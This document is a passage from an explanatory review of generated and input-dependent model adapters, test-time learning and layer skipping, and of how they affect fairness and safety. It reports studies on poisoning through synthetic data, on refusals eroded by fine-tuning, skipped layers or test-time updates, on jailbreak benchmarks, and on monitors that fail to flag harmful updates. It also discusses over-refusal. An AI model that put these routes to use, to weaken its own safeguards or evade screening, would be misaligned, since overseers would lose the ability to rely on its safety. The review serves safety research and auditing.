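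One experiment tested the generator on randomly chosen users, and another tested it on small, isolated clusters of users unlike those in the training data. On essays responding to news articles, GPT-4o gave the personalised model 2.03 out of 5 for random users and 1.65 for unusual ones. The base model's score also fell, from 1.86 to 1.55, so most of the drop isn't specific to the generator. On Reddit posts, the improvement over the base model was slightly larger for unusual users than for random ones. Adding more training users made little difference, but adding more varied ones helped. When the number of clusters in the training data rose from 10 to 50, the score for unusual users on classification tasks rose from about 0.51 to 0.56.

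These results concern how unusual a profile is, and the main ones are not broken down by demographic group. The scoring could also hide stereotyping, because GPT-4o saw the profile when it rated how well each answer suited the user, and it might have rewarded answers that matched a stereotype of the user's group. Tan and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that a generator will learn any stereotypes in users' data and encode them in the adapters, and they call for auditing methods.

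### The case that input-dependent adapters make models fairer

A single model for everyone isn't neutral either, because it works best for the people who dominate its training data. Some of the earliest work on generated adapters tried to correct this. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (Xiao, Held and colleagues, 2023) introduced HyperLoRA, which generates an adapter from a list of grammatical features and how common each one is in a dialect. Linguists had already compiled these lists for dozens of dialects, so HyperLoRA needs no text from a new dialect.

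Xiao and colleagues used rules to turn standard English sentences into dialect versions, and trained the generator to produce adapters that make the base model represent both versions alike. The base model was RoBERTa, a small model from 2019. They tested on each of five dialects in turn, after training on the other four. The table gives average scores over seven language tasks.

| Dialect absent from training | Standard English model | With generated adapter |
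|---|---|---|
| African American Vernacular English | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| Chicano English | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Indian English | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| Nigerian English | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | 72.1 | 72.5 |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served dialects shrank from 6.7 points to 6.1. Most of the gain for African American Vernacular English came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which scores vary a lot. The average gain on the other six tasks was about 0.1 points. An adapter trained on 1,000 sentences in that dialect did much better, averaging 77.4.

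However, making the adapter depend on the dialect did help. For Singapore English, one static adapter trained on the same four dialects lowered the average to 71.3, while the generated adapter raised it to 72.5. Xiao and colleagues also proposed a measure of coverage, the share of a new dialect's features (weighted by how common they are) that appear in the training dialects. A developer could use it to find gaps before training. Coverage didn't strongly predict scores in their own test, where training sets with coverage of 66%, 81% and 88% all averaged between 72.5 and 72.8.

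The dialect text was synthetic and differed from standard English only in grammar, not in vocabulary or subject. *DiaLLM* (2026) still describes language models as systematically worse on non-standard English, and notes that HyperLoRA addresses only a model's ability to understand a dialect, not to write in one.

The strongest evidence for fairness comes from speech recognition. *Hypernetworks for Personalizing ASR to Atypical Speech* (Müller-Eberstein, Yee and colleagues, 2024) used a generator to make a new adapter for Whisper, a speech recogniser trained mostly on typical speech, for every utterance. The speakers stutter, have Parkinson's disease or have dysarthria, a disorder that affects the muscles used in speech. The generator was not given anyone's diagnosis. The table gives the median percentage of words wrong for speakers who were not in the training data.

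| Group | Whisper | One static adapter | Generated adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 8.5 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Severe stuttering | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mild dysarthria | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Moderate dysarthria | 44.4 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Severe dysarthria | 100.0 | 83.3 | 58.3 |

Generated adapters matched or outperformed the static adapter for every group, and the groups that Whisper transcribed worst gained the most. But the generated adapters still left more than half the words wrong for people with severe dysarthria, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues point out that only two such speakers were in the training data. A generator trained only on people with Parkinson's disease did even worse on severe dysarthria, with a median error rate of 93.3%. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because retraining all of Whisper's weights on the full data reduced the median error rate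 to zero, though errors for some speakers remained high. The dysarthria data came from only 33 people, so the figures for severe cases are based on very few speakers.

These results come closest to a direct group-level test of generated adapters, and they are mixed. Personalisation reduced an inequality, but the group with the least data remained the worst off.

Knowing which group someone belongs to can also help predict their opinions. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a network that processes each text with different parts depending on the annotator's demographics, which improved predictions of subjective judgments, such as whether a comment is offensive. The method works best when annotators disagree a lot and their demographics strongly predict their ratings. However, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid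 Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that asking a model to answer as a member of a group often fails for the groups it is supposed to represent.

### Users with rare preferences

Users can be under-represented without belonging to a particular demographic group. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied personalised reward models. These models predict which of two answers a particular user would prefer, and developers use the predictions to train language models or to choose between answers.

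Personalisation allows a model to treat people differently, but common preferences still dominate what it learns. On one benchmark, a personalised method called VPL predicted correctly 86.7% of the time for users with common preferences and 50.3% for those with rare ones. Another personalised method, GPO, reached 88.8% and 34.0%. Standard training reached 87.9% and 56.7%, so both personalised methods did worse for users with rare preferences.

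Zhao and colleagues improved accuracy for both common and rare preferences by training a specialist model for each group of preferences and then teaching a single model to imitate all the specialists. The single model reached 91.1% accuracy for common preferences and 75.0% for rare ones, and it needed the group labels only during training. A developer therefore doesn't always have to sacrifice the majority's accuracy to help a minority, though the gap between the two groups remained large.

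### Stereotyping in models that adapt through the prompt

Nobody appears to have tested whether stereotyping or refusal rates differ between demographic groups when a language model uses generated adapters. The nearest evidence comes from models that learn about the user from the prompt. This evidence is particularly relevant to the on-device system, because its generator imitates such a model and so could copy its biases.

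Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, gave seven models six kinds of cue about a user's age, gender or ethnicity. For each kind of cue, they made 24 comparisons to look for differences in the answers on medical, legal, political and other topics. They found significant differences in 20 comparisons when users stated their group in a message, nine when the cue came from real past conversations, and only one when it was a name in the system message.

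Models' answers to non-binary users could be over five percentage points less accurate than their answers to men, both on identifying false medical claims and on judging who was at fault in a personal dispute. Models also suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, possibly because the models associated age with experience. This difference appeared only when users stated their age, so Weeber and colleagues warn that a test that states the user's group can exaggerate the bias in ordinary use.

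The type of cue that signals a user's demographic group can matter more than the group itself. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each cue changed the answers to 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal rights, with questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. When the type of cue was the same, the changes for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98. The changes for users of the same race correlated at only about 0.66 when the types of cue differed. Dialect correlated least with the other cues, at about 0.49.

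A generator that reads people's writing may respond more to features of the language than to any idea of who the writer is. Removing names and stated identities from the conditioning input wouldn't prevent that. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes language models as inferring users' characteristics from such implicit cues and storing them in their activations without being instructed to. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that the eight speech models it studied struggle to ignore irrelevant demographic information.

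Stereotyping can raise average accuracy and so be mistaken for successful personalisation. According to *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), adding a demographic profile brought five of seven models' answers closer to people's real answers on average, but it did so by making the answers for members of the same group more alike. Real conversation history partly offset this effect and helped most where the stereotyping was worst. This is a reason to prefer generators that read a person's own writing, like the on-device system, over those that read a description of the person.

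### Bias carried by ordinary-looking text

Social bias can also enter through training data that mention no social group, much as harmless-looking text gave a model a preference for Ronald Reagan in another experiment. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher model to express a stereotype, then had it write stories, computer code and solutions to maths problems. They discarded every example that referred to the stereotyped group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned ordinary models on the rest.

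They measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark of questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as who probably committed a crime. The correct answer is always "unknown". The bias score is

β × (1 − accuracy) × 100

where β is the tendency to choose the stereotyped answer. A model with a β of 0.5 that correctly answers "unknown" 60% of the time scores 20. The table gives the average rise in the score for four stereotypes, concerning Muslims, poor people, Black people and men as leaders.

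| Model | Trained on stories | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +16.4 | +5.5 |

These averages use each model's highest score during training, so they somewhat overstate the typical effect. Maths solutions had almost no effect, and the largest rise was 2.5.

The bias was specific to the target. At one fixed point in training, Llama's score rose by 31.7 for Muslims and fell by an average of 3.0 for other religions. The bias also appeared in free text. In the test about poverty, the share of biased answers rose from 18.8% to 80.4%. Cho and colleagues report little change in general ability, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

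When an unaltered teacher wrote the stories and code, the bias scores fell by 3 to 8 points, so text written by a model isn't harmful in itself. Cho and colleagues also tested a statistical screening method, which flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets about religion but only one of six about gender. Users also have to know which stereotype to look for.

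All of these models were static fine-tunes, so the experiment doesn't show that a generator would learn the same bias or pass it on to its adapters. The effect was usually stronger when the teacher and the student came from the same model family. A generator whose teacher is its own unaltered base model would learn little new bias this way. The danger is greater when a developer uses data that another model wrote.

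### How an auditor could tell the differences apart

An outside auditor can generate an adapter from each of two people's histories, leave the histories out of the prompt, and ask the model the same questions with each adapter. Any systematic difference in the answers must then come from the adapters.

Suppose the auditor prepares sets of past messages on the same subjects in four versions. Half are in standard English and half in a dialect, and half of each include a request for step-by-step explanations. The auditor then asks every modified model the same how-to, factual and salary questions, all in standard English. The salary questions specify the job, city, education and experience. The figures below are invented.

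| Message history | Answers that explain step by step | Correct factual answers | Average salary suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no request | 20% | 90% | $80,000 |
| Standard English, asks for steps | 85% | 90% | $80,000 |
| Dialect, no request | 20% | 82% | $76,000 |
| Dialect, asks for steps | 60% | 82% | $76,000 |

The rise from 20% to 85% is wanted personalisation. For people who write in dialect, the same request has less effect and the factual answers they get are less accurate, both signs of lower quality. The $4,000 salary difference is unequal treatment, because the qualifications are the same. A model that was merely worse at estimating salaries would probably err in both directions, but these suggestions are consistently lower. The auditor could also check for unequal refusals by adding a set of harmless requests and counting how many each model declines.

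To find out where the salary gap comes from, the auditor could give the base model the same histories in its prompt. If the gap appears there too, the generator may have copied it from a teacher model that read histories in this way. If the gap appears only with the adapters, the generator or its training data is the more likely cause. Repeating the test with other cues, as Weeber and colleagues recommend, would show whether the model responds to the dialect itself or to a guess about the writer's group, which might require different remedies.

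The choice of text also affects the result. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses matched conversations that differ only in cues such as food and hobbies and never name the group. This isolates the effect of the cues, but GPT-4o wrote the conversations, so they may not resemble how people talk. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses 100 excerpts from recorded conversations, and notes that most dialect evaluations have relied on synthetic or stylised text or on text without its context. An auditor would want both matched and recorded conversations, with enough cases for each group.

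Auditing a model's treatment of real users is also difficult because it requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and privacy rules often keep that information from developers. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban and Burrell, 2025) proposes training methods in which a developer and a fairness auditor work together without sharing the sensitive data. One method consistently reduced bias without making the model less useful, but another, which tries to make the model forget the sensitive attribute, had no clear benefit. The paper tested static LoRA classifiers, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for a generator that makes a new adapter for every user.

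## Safety behaviour when weights or computation change with the input

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence, and to answer harmless ones. Freezing the base model preserves the weights from that training, but refusals also depend on the adapter, which could make the model more likely to refuse with one conditioning input and less likely with another.

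Safety tests measure how often a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests, and ideally also how often it refuses harmless ones. Without the second figure, a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score.

### Adapters generated from safety policies

The most encouraging results come from a generator designed to make models safer. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) addresses the problem that different users may need different safety rules, depending on their age or country. Eight policies that can each be on or off give 256 combinations, which is too many to have a separate model for each. Putting the policies in the prompt works for any combination, but queries then averaged about 2,080 tokens, compared with about 580 with a generated adapter.

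The eight policies cover harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy and intellectual property. The system turns them into an adapter as follows:

1. A frozen encoder converts the text of each policy into an embedding.
2. Trained attention layers combine the embeddings into one. An operator can switch a policy off by masking it, which makes these layers ignore its embedding.
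3. A small network turns the combined embedding into A and B matrices, which every layer of the base model shares.
4. The base model answers the user's request with the adapter in place and no policies in the prompt.

To create the training data, Pathmanathan and Huang took requests labelled with the policy relevant to each. The base model answered every request four times, with all the policies in its prompt, all except the relevant one, only the relevant one, or none. The generator first learned to produce adapters that reproduce each answer under the matching mask. It then trained on pairs of answers, with the aim of making one more likely and the other less likely:

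| Policies switched on | Answer to make more likely | Answer to make less likely |
|---|---|---|
| All | Written with all policies | Written without the relevant one |
| All except the relevant one | Written without the relevant one | Written with all policies |
| Only the relevant one | Written with only that policy | Written with no policies |
| None | Written with no policies | Written with only the relevant one |

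In two of the four rows, the preferred answer is the one written without the relevant policy. The generator therefore learns, by design, to produce a less careful model for some conditioning inputs.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the system on two small reasoning models from DeepSeek. The table shows the safety rate with all policies on, measured as the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as safe. Deliberative alignment is a form of context distillation that trains a model on answers it generated with safety policies in its prompt.

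| Method | 1.5-billion-weight model | 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| Policies in the prompt | 0.875 | 0.936 |
| Deliberative alignment (static) | 0.845 | 0.970 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 0.901 | 0.976 |

Generated adapters can clearly improve on a base model's safety. They did better than the base model with the policies in its prompt, the setup that produced the training answers. Training on pairs of answers may explain this, since it teaches the difference between a more and a less careful answer as well as the answers themselves. The lead over deliberative alignment on the larger model is too small to mean much. Pathmanathan and Huang don't report how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from excessive caution.

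#### Switching a policy off

When the relevant policy was off, safety rates fell to 0.839 for the smaller model and 0.909 for the larger one. These figures are for a version without the training on pairs, so they are not perfectly comparable with those in the table. Pathmanathan and Huang count a lower rate here as a success because it shows that the switch works. The rates remained well above those of the base models, so the other policies, or the training in general, still gave some protection. Switching off the violence policy had less effect because the base model already refused most such requests.

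The training data contain 18 of the 256 combinations: all policies on, all off, one off, and one on. None has exactly two policies off. To test whether the generator could handle such cases, Pathmanathan and Huang switched off three different pairs and had a GPT model count how often the reasoning explicitly addressed each policy. For the larger model, switching off the misinformation and privacy policies reduced their counts from 266 to 61 and from 172 to 81, respectively. The count for the sexual content policy, which was still on, barely changed (97 to 100).

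The separation wasn't always that clean. Switching off the privacy and sexual-content policies raised the count for misinformation from 266 to 359, although the misinformation policy was unchanged. The counts also measure only what the model reasons about, so they are a poor guide to safety. With the sexual-content policy off, the model considered it less often but still answered safely. The safety of the answers is unknown for most of the 238 untrained combinations and for policies outside the eight.

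The safety of a system like this depends on the mask, so an operator who assigns an adult's settings to a child's account gets a less careful model even if the software has no fault. It also depends on the examples used to train the generator on each policy. About 30% of the training data concerned crime, but only 3.6% concerned self-harm and 3.4% intellectual property. If the test set has the same proportions, failing on half of the self-harm requests would lower a model's overall safety rate by less than two percentage points.

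#### Restoring refusals with a generated filter

A generator can also restore safety that a model has lost. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples can weaken refusals. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork to generate a filter for each fine-tuned model. The hypernetwork takes the model's average activations on a few sample prompts and outputs the weights of a small side network. The side network scores each request, triggers a refusal if the request is harmful and otherwise lets the fine-tuned model answer.

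Aliev and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned on datasets absent from the hypernetwork's training. Harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1% for every model, while task accuracy stayed within 1% of its previous level on average. This is impressive for a hypernetwork trained on only 18 fine-tuned models at a time. But the held-out models all shared a base model and LoRA settings with the training models, so a model fine-tuned in another way might be harder to repair. The filter changes once per model rather than with every request, so a developer can test it before anyone uses it.

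### Skipping layers

Safety can change with the input even when the base model's weights don't. Some systems save computation by skipping some of the model's layers for each token. A router, like the one in MoEGen, selects which layers to run, and a lightweight module may replace a skipped layer. This doesn't generate any weights, but the computation depends on the input in ways that developers can't list in advance.

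*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) compared two such systems, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, with the full Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that both are built on. Every model was given the same prompts, and the classifier WildGuard graded all the responses. The last column shows the paper's own system, also called SafeDepth. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Full model | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
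|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 8.3 | 41.7 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| Harmful responses, JailbreakBench attacks | 4.5 | 41.0 | 34.5 | 21.0 |
| Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest | 4.4 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 21.9 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 8.6 |

FlexiDepth, which skips layers, gave harmful responses to WildJailbreak requests five times as often as the full model. It also refused almost three times as often on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can sound dangerous. Skipping layers therefore made the model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, though it refused fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Ordinary benchmarks showed little sign of the problem, with FlexiDepth's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU falling only from 67.0% to 65.5%.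 The large increases in harmful responses were on requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, not on the plain harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

To find the cause, Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run the layers it would normally skip. Running them only while the model read the prompt reduced harmful responses on WildJailbreak to 9.6%, while running them only while it wrote the answer left the rate at 36.4%. Running all the layers throughout reduced it to 7.6%, about the same as for the full model. The percentages suggest that these tests used 250 prompts and the original comparison only 96, but that can't explain such a large difference. This is good evidence that skipping layers caused most of the harm, mainly while the model was reading the request.

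The model often still represented harmful requests as harmful, and a simple classifier reading the activations at layer 16 could separate harmful from harmless prompts very well. The model gave harmful answers to 62 of 200 harmful prompts even though the signal that they were harmful was present at layer 20. In some cases, skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Refusal therefore requires further computation after this signal appears.

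SafeDepth trains its router in two stages. The first uses general instructions and rewards good answers that use little computation. In the second, Li and Harris change individual decisions to run or skip a layer, regenerate the whole answer, and train the router on the changes that make it safe. Without this second stage, 46.8% of responses on WildJailbreak were harmful, and the model refused 15.2% of the harmless XSTest questions. As with generators, the problem is the lack of safety examples in training, without which nothing teaches the router to keep the layers that refusals need.

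The repair is only partial. SafeDepth still gives harmful responses on WildJailbreak more than three times as often as the full model, and only one fewer than DiffSkip out of 96 responses. It used about 30% less computation than the full model on maths problems but 35% more on WildJailbreak, where its answers were twice as long.

Llama-3-8B is from 2024, and nobody has shown that newer models depend on particular layers in the same way. If they do, generated adapters could cause a similar problem. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters affect every layer, so the adapter for one document might disturb the computation behind refusals while another leaves it intact. None of the Doc-to-LoRA experiments described so far tested this.

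### Learning from the text that users supply

In test-time learning, a model continues to train while people use it. There is no separate generator. Instead, an update rule changes an adapter after each new text:

Δₜ = U(Δₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the latest text, Δₜ₋₁ is the previous adapter and U is the update rule. A generated adapter H(c) depends only on the current conditioning input, whereas Δₜ depends on everything the system has learned from since its last reset. The system uses user input as training data without anyone having curated it.

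The users' texts come without correct answers, so the rule needs another goal. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, train the adapter to lower the perplexity of the input, which measures how surprising the model finds a text:

P(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The idea is that if a model predicts medical questions better, it will also answer them better. In a check on specialist questions, an update that made a batch of questions more probable also tended to make the correct answers more probable in 98.75% of cases.

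The method ignores any text with a perplexity below about 20 and weights the rest in proportion to their perplexity, so a text with a perplexity of 200 counts five times as much as one with 40. This makes sense for learning new vocabulary, but it gives the most influence over the adapter to the most unusual inputs, which a developer is least likely to have anticipated.

In tests by Hu and colleagues, test-time learning raised Llama-3-8B's word-overlap score on medical questions from 0.127 to 0.237 and its accuracy on school maths from 76.1% to 80.7%. When the model answered while it was still learning, with an update after every 100 inputs, the medical score rose only to 0.134. They did not test refusals, but they found that learning from other subjects made the model forget less maths when it updated a LoRA adapter than when it updated all the weights.

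#### Harmless instructions and harmful compliance

Evidence on refusals comes from a different update rule, test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, the system treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards responses that match it. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five small models this way on competition maths questions and measured how often they complied with harmful requests before and after training. In a further experiment, they added 50 harmless instructions from a public dataset to the maths questions, about three for every five. The table gives the percentage of requests from the benchmark JailbreakV-28k that got a harmful response.

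| Model | Before learning | After maths questions | After maths and harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 | 24 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 7 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Learning from maths alone made little difference, except that Llama-3.2-3B's harmful responses on another benchmark fell from 35% to 5%. Adding harmless instructions increased harmful compliance in all five models, though only slightly in two. Khattar and colleagues suggest that training rewarded the models for following instructions in general, including harmful ones. The voting system may also have contributed, because it compares the final token of each response, which works for a number but is almost meaningless for an open-ended answer. The runs with instructions may also have been longer, so extra training could explain some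 of the increase.

The learning can also make a model safer, depending on the mixture of requests it receives. When the maths questions came with harmful requests instead, harmful compliance fell in 13 of 15 comparisons. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, so they easily win the vote and the training reinforces them. However, accuracy in maths was lower. Llama-3.2-3B reached 31.5% after learning from maths alone, but only between 18% and 22% when harmful requests were included.

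Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, found that updates that persist through a conversation can raise harmful compliance. A model that passes a safety test before the updates begin can still become less safe after them. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-3B that became much less safe after a single update on harmless data. The researchers had deliberately trained it to be this fragile, so the result shows that such models can exist but not how common they are.

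### Resetting the adapter and screening the text

The simplest safeguard is to delete the adapter and start again from the base model. If a service does this after every conversation, changes caused by one user's text can't affect other users. Resetting doesn't protect the rest of the same conversation, and it discards anything useful the adapter has learned.

Research on when to reset a model has focused mostly on image classifiers. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, describe how errors accumulate until a continually updated classifier gives the same few labels to every image. Resetting it at fixed intervals prevents this, but accuracy drops sharply after each reset. They instead reset the classifier when its predictions become less varied than usual, and restore the layers nearest the output first because errors tend to begin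 there. On the hardest of their benchmarks, this method performed 44% better than the best previous one.

A similar warning sign might work for some failures in language models. Khattar and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B began many of its maths solutions with nearly the same phrase after training on a mixture that included harmful requests. But a model can stop refusing harmful requests while its answers remain as varied as before, so a reset triggered by repetition could come too late or not at all. Resets also don't fix a flawed generator, which would produce the same adapter again from the same document.

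A service can also screen each message before the model learns from it. Feng and colleagues tried this with Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It flagged all 100 of their harmful test conversations before the final request. The first flag came around the seventh message on average, after the adapter had already learned from the earlier ones. A service would therefore have to delete the adapter as well as reject the flagged message. Feng and colleagues don't report how often the screen would interrupt ordinary conversations.

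Monitoring the adapter instead of the text was much less successful. Feng and colleagues tested a detector that checks whether updates have raised the probability the model assigns to a fixed set of harmful answers. It flagged none of the 100 harmful conversations, even after they recalibrated it. When they had it check each update separately, it flagged 80% of the harmful conversations, but also 81% of 400 ordinary ones.

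Screening for harmful content wouldn't have helped with the 50 harmless instructions, because they contained nothing to flag. A service could instead restrict learning to the kind of task it is meant to improve. Khattar and colleagues tried such a rule, which gave no reward unless the most common answer was a number. It prevented the side effects of ordinary harmful requests in the one model they show, but failed against prompts designed to get around it. The rule might work well on the harmless instructions, since few of them would have numerical answers, but they didn't test this.

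## How the risks differ from those of static fine-tuning

Flawed data harm static fine-tunes as well as generators, so the comparison has to rest on points that an outsider could check.

| | Static fine-tuning | Generated changes |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct modified models | One per training run | Up to one per conditioning input |
| Did anyone test the model in use? | Usually | Usually not, because testers can only sample |
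| Where an error appears | On some or all queries, for every user | Possibly only after certain conditioning inputs |
| What it takes to reproduce an error | The query and the saved adapter | The query, plus the saved adapter or the means to generate it again |
| How to withdraw a faulty change | Replace one adapter | Retrain the generator and replace every stored adapter |
| Where to look for the cause | One training dataset | The conditioning input, the generator training data, or both |

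The number of possible models varies enormously between systems. Compliance2LoRA's eight safety policies give 256 combinations, few enough that a developer could generate and test them all. MoEGen's router can combine its codes in about 10¹⁸⁵ ways across the whole model. Most of these combinations will never occur, but a developer can't know in advance which ones will.

An operator who kept the right records can easily reproduce an error. One of CLIK's adapters has 21.2 million numbers, or about 42 megabytes at two bytes each, so it takes less storage to keep the document and note which version of the generator read it than to save the adapter. That doesn't work if the user has deleted the document, or if it never left the user's phone. In test-time learning, the operator would need either a saved copy of the adapter or every text since the last reset, in order.

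How easily a modification can be withdrawn depends less on whether it is static or input-dependent than on who holds the copies. A company that runs its own service can replace a static adapter in minutes. But *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) describes public hubs with hundreds of thousands of static adapters, and a publisher can't recall an adapter that other people have already downloaded.

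With either method, it is hard to trace a bad answer to the data that caused it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores individual fine-tuning examples by how much they degrade a model's safety. In a generator, each training example affects the weights that produce every adapter, so the same example could be harmless for one document's adapter and damaging for another's. None of the generator studies described so far tried to trace an output to the generator's training data.

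### A static change for the dialect example

The invented generator that learned from dialect messages gives dialect speakers half of the full shortening even when they haven't asked for brevity. Suppose that a developer instead fits one static change, b, to the same data, with equal numbers of the two kinds of message. Half of the targets are −1 and half are 0, so the average squared error is

½(b + 1)² + ½b²

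which is smallest at b = −0.5. Every answer, for every user, gets half of the full shortening.

Now test both on 1,000 prompts that never ask for brevity, 20 of them in dialect. The correct change is always 0.

| | Static change | Generated change |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the 980 standard-language prompts | 0.5 | 0 |
| Error on the 20 dialect prompts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average error | 0.5 | 0.01 |

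The generator's average error is 50 times smaller, yet a dialect speaker gets the same answer from both systems. The statically fine-tuned model's fault is visible in the first few answers anyone reads, so the developer would probably fix it before release. A tester without dialect prompts would never see the generator's fault, and a tester with 20 dialect prompts might still miss it because the average error is only 0.01.

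More data helps only the generator. If messages in dialect that don't ask for short answers make up a third of the data, the generator can learn the right rule. The best static change only moves from −0.5 to −0.33, because no single number suits both the people who asked for short answers and the people who didn't.

The example exaggerates the contrast by treating a static adapter as a constant. A real adapter's effect can vary with the query, because the adapter alters a network that then processes the query. If the message and the query are the same text, a static adapter could learn to shorten answers only for dialect speakers, as the generator does.

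### The case that nothing is new

A sceptic could go further and deny that generated changes pose a distinct problem at all. The base model and the generator together form a single function. Write f for the base model's computation and q for the query:

F(c, q) = f(q; θ + H(c))

F does not change after training. It is an ordinary program with two inputs, and a developer can test it on a sample of input pairs, just as developers test a static model on a sample of possible queries. On this view, the claim that a generator creates millions of untested models only means that F has many possible inputs.

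Static models can also go wrong selectively. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned models on stories from a teacher biased against Muslims, and the models became biased about Muslims but not about other religions.

The best sceptical argument is that prompting already adapts a model to its input, yet few people think it creates a new model. *Learning without training* (2025) showed that, in a simple transformer block, text in the prompt has exactly the same effect as a rank-1 change to the weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to the designs behind Gemma, Llama and other current models.

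The core of the proof is short. In each block, attention first mixes information from the prompt into the vector for the current token, and a second part, the MLP, then processes that vector. Let z be the vector that enters the MLP without the prompt, z_C the vector that enters it with the prompt, and W one of the MLP's matrices. Add to W the matrix

ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Since zᵀz = ‖z‖², the result is

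(W + ΔW)z = Wz + W(z_C − z) = Wz_C

The altered matrix therefore gives exactly the same output without the prompt as the original matrix gave with it. ΔW is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it is a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Also adjusting the block's output scale accounts for the information that bypasses the MLP, and repeating the procedure layer by layer covers the whole model.

Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3, with prompts such as a request for a Martian weather forecast as given by a slightly annoyed robot. With enough numerical precision, the altered model produced the same text without the prompt as the original did with it. In this sense, the base model already generates a change to its own weights from every prompt.

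### After the document has left the context

The equivalence is exact, but the formula for ΔW contains z, which differs for every token. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore had to recompute the change for each new token, which required the original prompt. A Doc-to-LoRA adapter stays the same for every token of every later query, and the operator can delete the document as soon as the adapter exists. Goldwaser and colleagues mention separate work that combines the per-token changes into one reusable change, which would bring prompting closer to Doc-to-LoRA.

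Suppose a shop converts its refund policy into an adapter in March and changes the policy in May, and in June a customer gets the old answer. The record of the conversation contains only a question and a wrong answer, so anyone reviewing the complaint also needs to know which adapter was active and which document it came from. If the policy had been in the prompt, the reviewer could have found the outdated sentence in the record. Software that scans prompts for suspicious instructions would also miss anything that entered through the adapter, unless it had scanned the document too.

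With static fine-tuning, the source of a behaviour is also hidden, because the training data don't appear in the conversation. But somebody has to decide to start a training run, and usually tests the result. Changes generated from the input are as fast as prompting and as invisible as fine-tuning, and this combination is the best reason to treat them as a separate risk.

Most of the other differences are matters of degree. Base models have had far more training in using text in the prompt than any generator has had in turning text into weights, and Text-to-LoRA was trained on only 479 tasks. Developers also test base models extensively with text in the prompt. A generator with comparable training and testing might be just as dependable. Prompting isn't always transparent either, because companies often put instructions in a system message that they can read but users can't.

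### Static fine-tuning has its own surprises

Static fine-tuning is not itself a safe baseline. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, researchers beginning with Qi and colleagues in 2023 have found that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training even when the data are ordinary, harmless instructions.

Later work suggests the damage can be severe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that models answered harmfully from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a test of usefulness would have given little warning. Randomly chosen examples were about as damaging as those that conflicted most or least with the model's safety training, so a developer couldn't have prevented the harm by removing a few suspicious examples.

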